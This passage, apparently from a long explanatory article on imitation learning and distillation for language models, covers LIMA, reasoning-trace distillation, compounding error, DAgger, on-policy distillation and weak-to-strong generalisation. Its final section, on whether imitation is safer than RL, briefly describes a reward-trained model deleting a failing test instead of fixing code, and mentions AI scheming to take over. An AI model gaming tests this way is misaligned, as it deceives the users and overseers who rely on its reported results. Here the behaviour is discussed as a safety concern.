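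"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on exactly 1,000 examples. Three-quarters came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained with RL 65% of the time. The model also beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved results, but adding more examples did not.

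Zhou and colleagues relied mainly on preference ratings, which had also made the copies of ChatGPT look good. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy instead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school-level maths problems. On new maths problems, the first got 14.7% right and the second 46.5%. Across several tasks, accuracy P grew with the number of examples D as a power law:

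P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, doubling the accuracy would take sixteen times as many examples. Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes and found that 100 examples removed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept declining as they added data. They called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* likewise argues that some of the intuitions in LIMA were right but for the wrong reasons, since the history of deep learning suggests that more data will keep helping.

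But a model that keeps improving with more examples may still be learning to use abilities it already had. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore restate the hypothesis as a claim about information. They define the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

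C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Nobody can compute this minimum, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. The researchers built programs containing a prompt, a set of training examples or a small change to the weights, and used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. If the model assigns a text probability p, the text compresses to about −log₂ p bits, which is the cloning loss in different units. Demonstrations to which the model already assigns high probability therefore add little to the program's length.

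The pre-trained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school-level maths without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs added little. For the small model SmolLM3, it took a program of about six gigabytes to reach the best score before its developers post-trained it, and about a kilobyte afterwards, though the post-training included practice data for the test.

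On this evidence, the hypothesis is roughly right about respectable scores on familiar tasks but less helpful for explaining the highest scores. The hypothesis also doesn't distinguish cloning from RL. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that either method can draw out behaviour a model could already produce, and that good enough demonstrations can also pass on behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

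### Demonstrations that include the working

ChatGPT's answers in 2023 mostly gave finished solutions, so the training data for a student model left out the false starts and checks that might have led to them. From early 2025, developers could train on the reasoning traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1. These traces contain long attempts at a problem, including mistakes, corrections and new attempts.

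*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on R1's output scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. The model also scored higher on every benchmark in the comparison than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) published both their data and their method. After more than a thousand smaller experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without RL, on 1.2 million maths, code and science examples, using traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, was the best open-data model of its size in June 2025.

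| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 2.0% | 42.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (expert questions) | 12.7% | 10.2% |

Of these tests, the researchers had used only GPQA to choose their method, so the improvement did not come only from tuning the data to the benchmarks. The last row resembles the 2023 results. The score on Humanity's Last Exam didn't rise, perhaps because longer reasoning can't supply an obscure fact the model never learned.

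The traces account for only part of the change. Guha and colleagues also had a better base model than LLaMA and concentrated on three subjects, and narrow data had already worked much better than broad data in 2023. The amount of data also mattered, especially for small student models. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-weight model trained on about a thousand traces scored 10% on AIME, compared with 37% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples, though DeepSeek had also started from a model specialised in mathematics.

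The choice of teacher affects the results, but the most capable teacher isn't always the best one. In *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025), students taught by AM-Thinking-v1 scored 72.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.2% for those taught by Qwen3-235B and 52.8% for those taught by DeepSeek-R1. Guha and colleagues got better results with QwQ-32B as the teacher than with DeepSeek-R1, even though QwQ scored lower on the tests they cared about. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), the student learned better from its own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's. De la Fuente and Conmy saw the same pattern with explanations. This pattern is one reason for interest in on-policy distillation, in which a student trains on its own text.

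### Damaging the traces

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged reasoning traces to find out which parts a student model needs. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 traces from a preview version of QwQ. Some versions of the data had wrong content, and others had steps missing or out of order. When they reordered steps, they left the final written solution intact.

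| Training traces | Average on four maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving the solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

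Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps hardly does. That is too strong, given the fall to 2.7%, but a student model can evidently learn well despite a lot of bad arithmetic. It learns much less well when the steps don't follow from one another.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of wrong answers on a larger scale in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. The model Qwen3-4B attempted 3,000 maths problems sixteen times each, producing about 22,000 correct traces and 26,000 incorrect ones. Students trained only on the incorrect traces improved 95% as much as students trained only on the correct ones. The result held across several models, and the two groups' average scores on science, programming and general reasoning differed by only about a point.

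Yu and colleagues also trained models on problems they could already solve. For Qwen3-8B, they used 444 problems that its base version answered correctly at least seven times out of eight. Training on many solutions to these problems improved the model about as much as training on 3,000 randomly chosen ones. The model can't have gained much from learning the answers, so the researchers argue that it learned to sustain and organise reasoning with knowledge it already had.

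Whether a student learns this behaviour still depends on the loss. For short solutions of about 400 tokens, Yu and colleagues got better results with −p than with the usual −log p. For traces of about 9,000 tokens, −p did much worse, and two of the students trained with it averaged more than 20,000 tokens. Long traces contain more changes of direction, marked by words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and −p gives little weight to unlikely tokens like these.

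*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) complicates the idea that structure is what matters. It trained models from scratch on problems with traces from a formal solver. Traces unrelated to the problem worked about as well as correct ones, and led to better results on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that unrelated steps did serious harm. One possible explanation is that their student already had some reasoning ability, which the jumbled traces disrupted, while a model trained from scratch had none.

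### When a clone does better than its demonstrators

People often say that imitation can't surpass the demonstrator, and Gudibande and colleagues described the copied model's abilities as a rough upper limit. The training objective supports a narrow version of this claim. Suppose each response y earns a score s(y). If the clone's probabilities p match the demonstrators' frequencies q exactly, then

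Σ p(y | x) · s(y) = Σ q(y | x) · s(y)

A perfect clone that samples its answers from its own probabilities will, on average, score exactly as well as the demonstrators on the training prompts. A model can do better if it chooses answers from its probabilities in a different way, or if training makes it an imperfect clone.

In the experiment with random digits, Li and colleagues first replaced 70% of the digits, and each replacement had a one-in-ten chance of being right. The correct digit therefore appeared 37% of the time (30% untouched plus 7% by luck), and each of the nine wrong digits appeared 7% of the time. A perfect clone would get most digits wrong if it sampled at random, but every digit right if it always wrote the most probable one. When the researchers replaced all the digits, every digit appeared 10% of the time and the data no longer favoured the correct one. Li and colleagues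 didn't test this explanation, but it fits the sudden drop from 62.0% to 2.7%.

Developers can adjust how strongly a model favours its most probable output with a setting called temperature, T:

p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, the correct digit's probability rises from 37% to 76%, and at T = 0.25 it rises to 99%. The same calculation applies to a crowd of experts who make independent mistakes. Each may often be wrong, but if their wrong answers are scattered, the right answer can still be the most common one. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained a model on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, and at a low temperature it played at about 1,500.

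Lowering the sampling temperature makes a clone repeat errors that most demonstrators share more often. If 60% of demonstrators believe the same myth and 40% know it is false, a clone repeats the myth 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, and every time if it always outputs its most probable answer.

Experts can also complement one another. A model trained on answers from a chemist and a historian, each writing only about their own subject, could do better across both subjects than either person. The early autopilots flew more smoothly than their pilots for a different reason, which was that the learning program was too simple to reproduce every small movement of the stick.

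A student may also start out more capable than its demonstrator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and it did better than its supervisor. On language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when they added a loss term that reinforced its own confident predictions. The gain was much smaller when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred.

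The labels only have to show such a student which of its existing abilities to use. If a supervisor mislabels a fifth of film reviews at random, a student that understands the reviews can't predict the errors, so it will fit the labels best by recognising the reviewer's opinion. But if the supervisor always takes sarcasm literally, a strong student can learn that pattern, and with enough training it will reproduce the mistake.

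Yu and colleagues' students can be seen as an example of this. One of them trained only on traces that ended in wrong answers, yet its accuracy on those same problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%. It did better than its demonstrations but not better than its teacher, whose original attempts were correct 46% of the time. In Li and colleagues' study, one student solved 40% of the AIME 2024 problems and its teacher solved 33%, a difference of only two problems out of thirty.

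Li and colleagues' students outperformed their teacher, QwQ, more convincingly at following instructions, which it hadn't taught them. QwQ scored 42.5% on a test of this skill, while its students scored between 70% and 76%. The students had scored 78.7% before training, and training on a few thousand maths and coding problems left most of the skill in place.

A clone can therefore surpass its demonstrators when their errors cancel out or when it already has abilities they lack. None of these experiments shows that a clone can improve indefinitely by copying, and *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that surpassing human intelligence may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

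### What transfers, and what evaluators notice

A student model easily learns tone, layout and the habit of refusing, sometimes from a thousand examples or fewer. It can also learn facts that the demonstrations contain, but a broad set of conversations contains too few facts to make a small model as knowledgeable as its teacher. Reasoning transfers well when the demonstrations show connected steps, there are enough of them, and the student already has much of the relevant knowledge.

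One way to judge whether a student is ready is to let it try each problem several times before training. Li and colleagues found that training on traces raised a model's accuracy about as much as giving the original model 2 to 16 attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Llama 3.1 8B solved less than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and gained little from training. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, but they don't prove that all distilled reasoning was present before training. OpenThinker3's base model solved only 2% of the HMMT problems, and Guha and colleagues' results don't show how many more it could have solved with a hundred attempts at each.

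Style can hide these differences from a judge. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the maths answers of the two models they had trained. It chose the model trained on LIMA's general examples 84.4% of the time and the model trained on maths 0.24% of the time, even though the maths-trained model was right three times as often. But it chose the more accurate model on questions that required combining several facts, so a judge's bias can vary with the task.

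When a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators have more text that might impress them. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps from the training traces, the student model used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its average maths score fell by about three points. When they shuffled the steps, more than 92% of the student's responses began with a word like "alternatively", even though there was no earlier reasoning to reconsider.

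A model can reach a correct answer through invalid working. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used artificial school-level maths problems in which a computer can check every step. Only 0.5% of correct answers came with invalid working when a problem needed 15 operations, but 31.6% did at 23 operations. Scoring answers is enough to find out whether a student model can solve such problems, but an evaluator also has to check the steps to find out whether it learned its teacher's method.

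## What happens when a cloned model reaches situations its examples did not cover?

The share of invalid working in that last test rose with the number of operations. Long tasks are hard for a clone partly because each of its actions changes the situation it faces next. If a cloned driver steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the car near the edge of the road, where the human driver never went. The clone has no example to copy, so it is more likely to make another mistake and go further off course. Researchers call this compounding error. It can affect a language model too. If the model writes a wrong number in the third line of a calculation, it has to continue from something no demonstrator wrote.

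### How errors add up

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a clone chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visits, and then performs a task of T steps by itself. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

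clone's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the extra loss can be as high as 10. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra loss would be only 0.1, which is the number of steps times the error rate (Tε).

The square is easiest to understand by imagining a clone that never recovers. It has a chance of about ε of making its first mistake at any given step, and that mistake ruins every step that remains. The expected number of ruined steps is therefore about

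ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≈ 5

This is half the bound but fifty times the figure for mistakes that don't compound. Doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the damage.

Mistakes matter much less when they are easy to undo. Ross and colleagues show that if any single mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the clone's total loss over T steps is at most uTε more than the expert's. But ε is the clone's error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, and a recording of the expert gives no information about that rate.

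### Asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

Pomerleau's shifted camera images were an early way to supply the missing examples. Ross and colleagues proposed a more general method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The expert first demonstrates the task, and the clone trains on the recordings. The clone then performs the task while a computer records every situation it reaches. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. A new clone trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds, the expert can also take control part of the time, because a poor clone may spend too long in situations that a better one would never reach.

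In the racing game Super Tux Kart, ordinary cloning did not improve as a person drove more laps, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The ordinary clone often got stuck against an obstacle, since none of its examples started from that position. DAgger's clones also got stuck at first, but then learned from the program's labels how to get free.

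DAgger helped less when a mistake had little effect on what came next. In a handwriting recognition test, the clone used its prediction of each letter only as a clue to the next one, and DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

DAgger takes a lot of work when the expert is a person. To apply it to a language model, someone would have to read the model's unfinished answers and write the correct next word at each point.

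### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also fail in situations that look familiar, because it has learned to respond to something that accompanies the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it never brakes, because the light doesn't come on until the brakes are applied.

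The usual checks can miss this fault. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for several frames each time. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the frame where each braking starts and the frame where it ends, so it matches the driver's actions in 980 of the 1,000 frames, even though a car that followed it would never brake.

de Haan and colleagues point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. The researchers trained two clones, one of which could also see where the car had recently been.

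| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A driving clone that was also given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better but drove worse. The path reveals what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it, so the clone can predict well by repeating the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes a way to reduce it using only recordings. The method requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue.

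When nobody knows which cue is misleading, de Haan and colleagues train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a different clone for each guess about which inputs matter. They then ask the expert about situations where the clones disagree, or let the clones act and compare their rewards. Their method required far fewer expert queries than DAgger.

The problem remains unsolved in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists robots that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It notes that no fix for one case has been shown to work for another, except questioning the expert as DAgger does, which is laborious. The model that recommends an ambulance whenever it reads the word "chest" has the same fault. A language model's own earlier text can mislead it in a similar way, as with the fast-food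 chatbot and its cheeseburgers.

### When length stops mattering

The classical bound quickly becomes uninformative for language models. For a response of T = 10,000 tokens and an error rate of ε = 0.001, the bound T²ε is 100,000 mistakes, but the model can make at most 10,000. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the usual loss for language models, −log p, can avoid any dependence on length.

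Their proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. Until the clone first does something the expert wouldn't do, the two have been in the same situations. The probability that they disagree at some point in an attempt is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. If the total reward for an attempt lies between 0 and R, a disagreement can cost at most R, however early it happens. Foster and colleagues then show that the log loss keeps the probability of a disagreement low. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the result is

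expert's expected reward − clone's expected reward ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of rules for acting that the learner can choose from, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with R = 1, a million possible rules, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the clone loses at most 0.014 however long the task is.

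The result depends on three assumptions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's rule exactly. The total reward must stay within the same range as the task gets longer, which is true of a maths problem graded right or wrong but not of a game that awards a point at every step. The learner must also use the same weights at every step, as language models do, because otherwise the number of possible rules grows with the length of the task.

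Learning is slower when demonstrators vary their answers, as most writers do, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. Length still doesn't matter for problems graded right or wrong, but if every step earns a point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clones lost no more reward on long tasks than on short ones. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no method that questions the expert during training can always do better than cloning. This result was puzzling because developers were finding that such methods worked better in practice.

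### On-policy distillation

The method that developers have adopted is called on-policy distillation, and it resembles DAgger with a teacher model in place of the human expert. Muse Glimmer's extra training stage was of this kind. Training repeats these steps:

1. The student model writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given each token, following the student's own earlier tokens.
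3. Each token receives a score, log p_teacher − log p_student.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is log(0.05/0.4), or −2.1. If the student gave it 0.1 and the teacher would have given it 0.3, the score is +1.1. The average of these scores over the student's own writing is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so raising it moves the student towards the teacher. Every token has its own score, unlike in ordinary RL, and the teacher doesn't have to write anything.

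Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* confirms an earlier finding by Qwen3's developers that the method can match RL on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Fu, Huang and colleagues report that the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 have also used this method or a similar one. It can also transfer habits. LMSYS (2026) used it to teach a model its teacher's shorter style of reasoning, without rewarding correct answers, and the model's performance held up.

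The gains depend heavily on the teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that even a teacher with a higher benchmark score must think in ways compatible with the student's and be able to do something the student hasn't already seen in training.

On-policy distillation also moves part of the original problem to the teacher, because the student now trains in the situations it actually reaches and the teacher has to judge text it would never have written. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared a teacher's scores with the correct answers to 500 maths problems. The teacher, which had four billion weights, gave negative scores to the answer tokens in 20% of the student's correct responses and positive scores in 41% of its incorrect ones. More capable teachers gave mostly negative scores, whether or not the answer was right. The blog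 post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) describes other research that found token-by-token scoring brittle on long tasks, where the method should be most useful because errors compound.

### Noisy teachers

Two papers from June 2026 try to explain why on-policy training does better in practice even though cloning should be enough in theory. Each drops a different assumption made by Foster and colleagues.

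*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a demonstrator who knows the right action but sometimes slips. At each step, the demonstrator acts correctly with probability 1 − η and otherwise takes an action drawn from a noise distribution. The student should learn what the demonstrator would do without the slips.

Suppose that η is 5% and the task has 100 steps. Only 0.6% of the demonstrations (0.95¹⁰⁰) are free of slips from start to finish. If a slip leads somewhere else, hardly any of the recordings show what to do near the end of a correct attempt. Sriraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to

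(1 − η)^−(T + 2)

For a 5% slip rate, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and 32,000 for 200 steps. A student that can ask the demonstrator questions avoids this growth. Once it has learned the early steps, it can reach the later ones by itself, and the demonstrator's advice there is still right at least 95% of the time. The number of questions it needs grows no faster than the square of the number of steps.

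The researchers tested this with small models that added 31 numbers and kept only the remainder after dividing by seven, writing out the intermediate steps. With a perfect teacher, most methods worked, and models learned fastest by cloning. With a teacher that made mistakes 20% of the time and wrote nonsense after its first mistake, models learned nothing from cloning, or from standard on-policy distillation even after more than a million interactions with the teacher. Only the researchers' own variant worked, reaching perfect accuracy.

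In the variant, the student writes its most probable token at every step instead of sampling. This filters out scattered errors, as with the partly randomised digits in the reasoning traces, so the student stays on the correct path. The experiment therefore supports the theory, but it does not explain why ordinary on-policy distillation succeeds elsewhere, since that method failed in the conditions that were supposed to favour it.

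In a second test, a model with 270 million weights learned school-level maths from a teacher model with a billion. When the teacher wrote normally, all the on-policy methods did much better than cloning, even though there was little noise. Something other than noise must have contributed to their advantage, and the difference in size between the models is an obvious candidate.

### Teachers the student can't match

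Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, argue that this kind of mismatch is what matters. They first removed the mismatch by training a model with RL and using the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The student could represent this teacher because the two had the same architecture. On number puzzles and two sets of maths problems, ordinary cloning fully matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was no more accurate and no faster. When the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model that solves over 95% of the school-level maths problems, the cloned student fell well short.

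Zhang and colleagues explain the difference with a problem that arises even when a task has only one step, so that errors have no chance to compound. Suppose a teacher nearly always solves a problem by a method that is too hard for the student, and uses a simpler method once in a thousand answers. Both methods give the right answer. Nearly all the demonstrations are useless to the student, and the few it could learn from are rare. They define

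C = max π*(y | x) / π_teacher(y | x)

where π* is the best student that training could produce, and the maximum is over all prompts x and responses y. In this example C is about 1,000. They prove that for some problems any method that learns only from recorded demonstrations needs a number of them proportional to C. In on-policy distillation, the student can try the simpler method itself and have the teacher score it.

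This helps only if the teacher's scores favour correct answers among the responses the student can write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the condition with points on a plane, where a point earns a reward if it is on or above the horizontal axis. The teacher's points are scattered around (−2, 2), and two students each imitate them as closely as they can. One student can move its points only up and down. It settles around (0, 2), where 98% of its points earn the reward. The other can move its points only along the diagonal where both coordinates are equal. It settles around (0, 0), where half its points earn nothing.

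In real models too, a student can differ greatly from its teacher in ways that hardly affect its score. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an eight-billion-weight student distilled from it. The frequency of the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but accuracy on competition maths differed by only 5.5. They also distilled a small model from each of two teachers of equal size. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one teacher, but only to 27.1% with the other.

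The two June papers disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats cloning when an RL-trained teacher has the same architecture as the student. Sriraman and colleagues take it as established that it does, and attribute the advantage to noise. Zhang and colleagues tested this case and found no advantage. Both could be right if their teachers made mistakes at different rates. An experimenter could test this by keeping Zhang and colleagues' models and raising the temperature at which the teacher writes its demonstrations, to see whether cloning then does worse than on-policy distillation.

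### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

RL also trains a model on its own responses, so some of these arguments apply to it. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, states its conclusion in its title. Two other papers from that year, by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, found that a model forgets less of what it could do before when it is trained with RL than with SFT.

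A simple calculation suggests why RL might make a model forget less than copying does. Suppose a model solves a quarter of the problems in a set, and training makes it always produce one of the correct answers it could already give, in the same proportions as before. By the same reasoning as for the filtered blackmail transcripts, the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one is log 4, or about 1.4. If the model instead copies someone else's correct answers, and their wording differs from its own by 0.05 per token on the same measure, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is 50. Both kinds of training end with correct answers, but copying changes far more about how the model writes. Real RL doesn't match this ideal exactly, and it can change a model a lot if training continues for long enough.

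On this account, the source of the demonstrations should matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their number puzzles, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained the models on targets up to 100, then gave them larger numbers and targets up to 300. Students that cloned the RL-trained teacher did about as well as the teacher on the new puzzles. Students that cloned ready-made solutions did much worse, and their accuracy fell further from the familiar puzzles to the new ones.

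Forgetting followed the same pattern. After training on school-level maths, students of the RL-trained teacher lost less than half a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while students of DeepSeek-V3.2 lost more than two. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor generalisation and forgetting come from the training data and are not inherent in SFT. Their result agrees with *MixSD* and *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, which both reduced forgetting while still using cloning.

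This is good evidence against the claim that cloning can only memorise, but it doesn't show that RL is unnecessary. The teacher whose demonstrations generalised so well had learned the task through RL, so the experiment shows that cloning can pass on an ability RL produced but leaves open whether cloning human demonstrations could have produced it. The two sets of puzzle solutions may also have differed in how much working they showed, which could affect generalisation regardless of who wrote them.

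### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to get more out of demonstrations. It involves working out what they have in common and training the model to pursue it. This addresses the lack of a goal, which Bain and Sammut saw as the weakness of cloned autopilots.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes each response by eight numbers, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the responses of the model being trained, using only these numbers. That model then trains with RL to write responses that the classifier labels as demonstrations, and the researchers keep retraining the classifier as the model changes. Because the classifier is simple, they can see which features it rewards.

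A Qwen model with three billion weights was trained on demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for either adults or children. Another model then compared its answers with those of the original.

| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Cloning, then inferred reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

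The inferred reward was more useful than cloning when demonstrations were scarce, and combining it with cloning helped in both cases. However, some of the information came from another model, whose judgements of quality made up two of the eight features. Rewarding the cloned model directly on those two ratings gave a win rate of 73.8%, lower than cloning alone. So the demonstrations also contributed, by showing how much of each quality a good answer has.

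### Cloning that leaves room for RL

A developer who plans to use RL after cloning needs a model that still tries a range of actions, because RL can reward only what the model does. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary cloning can rule out good actions too early. Suppose a robot's demonstrator faced some situation twice and turned left both times. A clone that matches these frequencies will always turn left. If the demonstrator would sometimes have turned right, and turning right works better, RL can't reinforce the right turn because the clone never tries it.

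Wagenmaker and colleagues instead estimate what the demonstrator might have done, given how little the data reveal. If the demonstrator was seen N times in a situation with A possible actions, and chose action a on N_a of those occasions, the estimated probability of a is

(N_a + 1) / (N + A)

If the demonstrator turned left in two examples out of two, this estimate gives a 50% probability to turning left and about 17% to each of the other three actions. If the demonstrator turned left in 200 out of 200, it gives 98.5% to turning left. The model therefore explores where it has few examples and copies closely where it has many. In theory, mixing a small amount of this estimate into the ordinary clone barely reduces performance before RL. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is less efficient, because it also disturbs actions that the examples strongly support.

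In a simulated kitchen with 16 tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 23.5% of the time, and ordinary clones 22.2%. The researchers then let both practise 2,000 times and used the results to choose the best of several proposed actions at each step. This raised the success rates to 63.4% for the robots trained this way and 36.3% for the ordinary clones. A real robot arm that had practised 100 times picked up a banana in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for the ordinary clone.

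Language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, but a response that appears once in a million attempts is out of reach in practice. For the same reason, Goldberg advises demonstrating "I don't know" before rewarding it.

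## Is imitating people safer than optimising for their approval?

RL can reinforce useful actions that no demonstrator would have taken, but it can also reinforce harmful ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees this as a simple reason to think imitation is safer. A clone won't deliberately do anything its demonstrator wouldn't, whereas a model trained on people's approval may find creative and harmful ways to earn it. For example, if a user asks for help with a program that fails a test, a clone of an honest programmer will try to repair the program, but a model rewarded whenever the test passes might delete the test.

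In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano describes an ideal "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does it. The copycat wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. This guarantee is unusually simple, but it holds only for an exact copy, which takes each action as often as the user would in every situation. Real clones are approximate copies, and developers usually train them further with RL.

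### When the copy can't be exact

Christiano first answers three easier objections. A person can't be in an AI's situation, but they can operate the AI by remote control, so that their actions take the same form as the AI's. If the task is too hard for a person, they can demonstrate it with help from another AI. Predicting a person may seem a roundabout way to solve a problem, but the predictor can use ordinary AI techniques, such as planning algorithms.

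The serious problem is that people and machines have different abilities. Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in about three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. The person would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly. By many natural measures, however, the best imitation is to fail every time, because failing matches the person on 5% of attempts and stacking slowly never does.

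The cloning loss can rank the two behaviours the same way, but only by a small margin. Suppose the robot can manage a three-second stack once in a thousand attempts, and treat each attempt as a single action. If the robot fails on all its other attempts, its average loss is 6.56. If it stacks slowly on half its attempts instead, the loss rises to 6.60, because no demonstration contains a slow stack. A real network might avoid this by copying the movement moment by moment, since slow and fast stacks involve much the same movements. But the objective doesn't guarantee it, and Christiano concludes that the outcome depends on how a system approximates a goal it can't reach.

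A small language model that copies a larger one can be in the same position as the robot, as the student was when its teacher nearly always used a method that was too hard for it. Schulman told Patel that models have trouble fitting even high-quality human writing perfectly. He said that someone building ChatGPT without RL would want several rounds of fine-tuning in which people edited the model's own outputs.

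Christiano's fallback is to maximise either a goal inferred from the demonstrations or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. This would let the robot stack slowly, but it brings back the risk that a model will find a harmful way to score well.

### Copying the planning behind a decision

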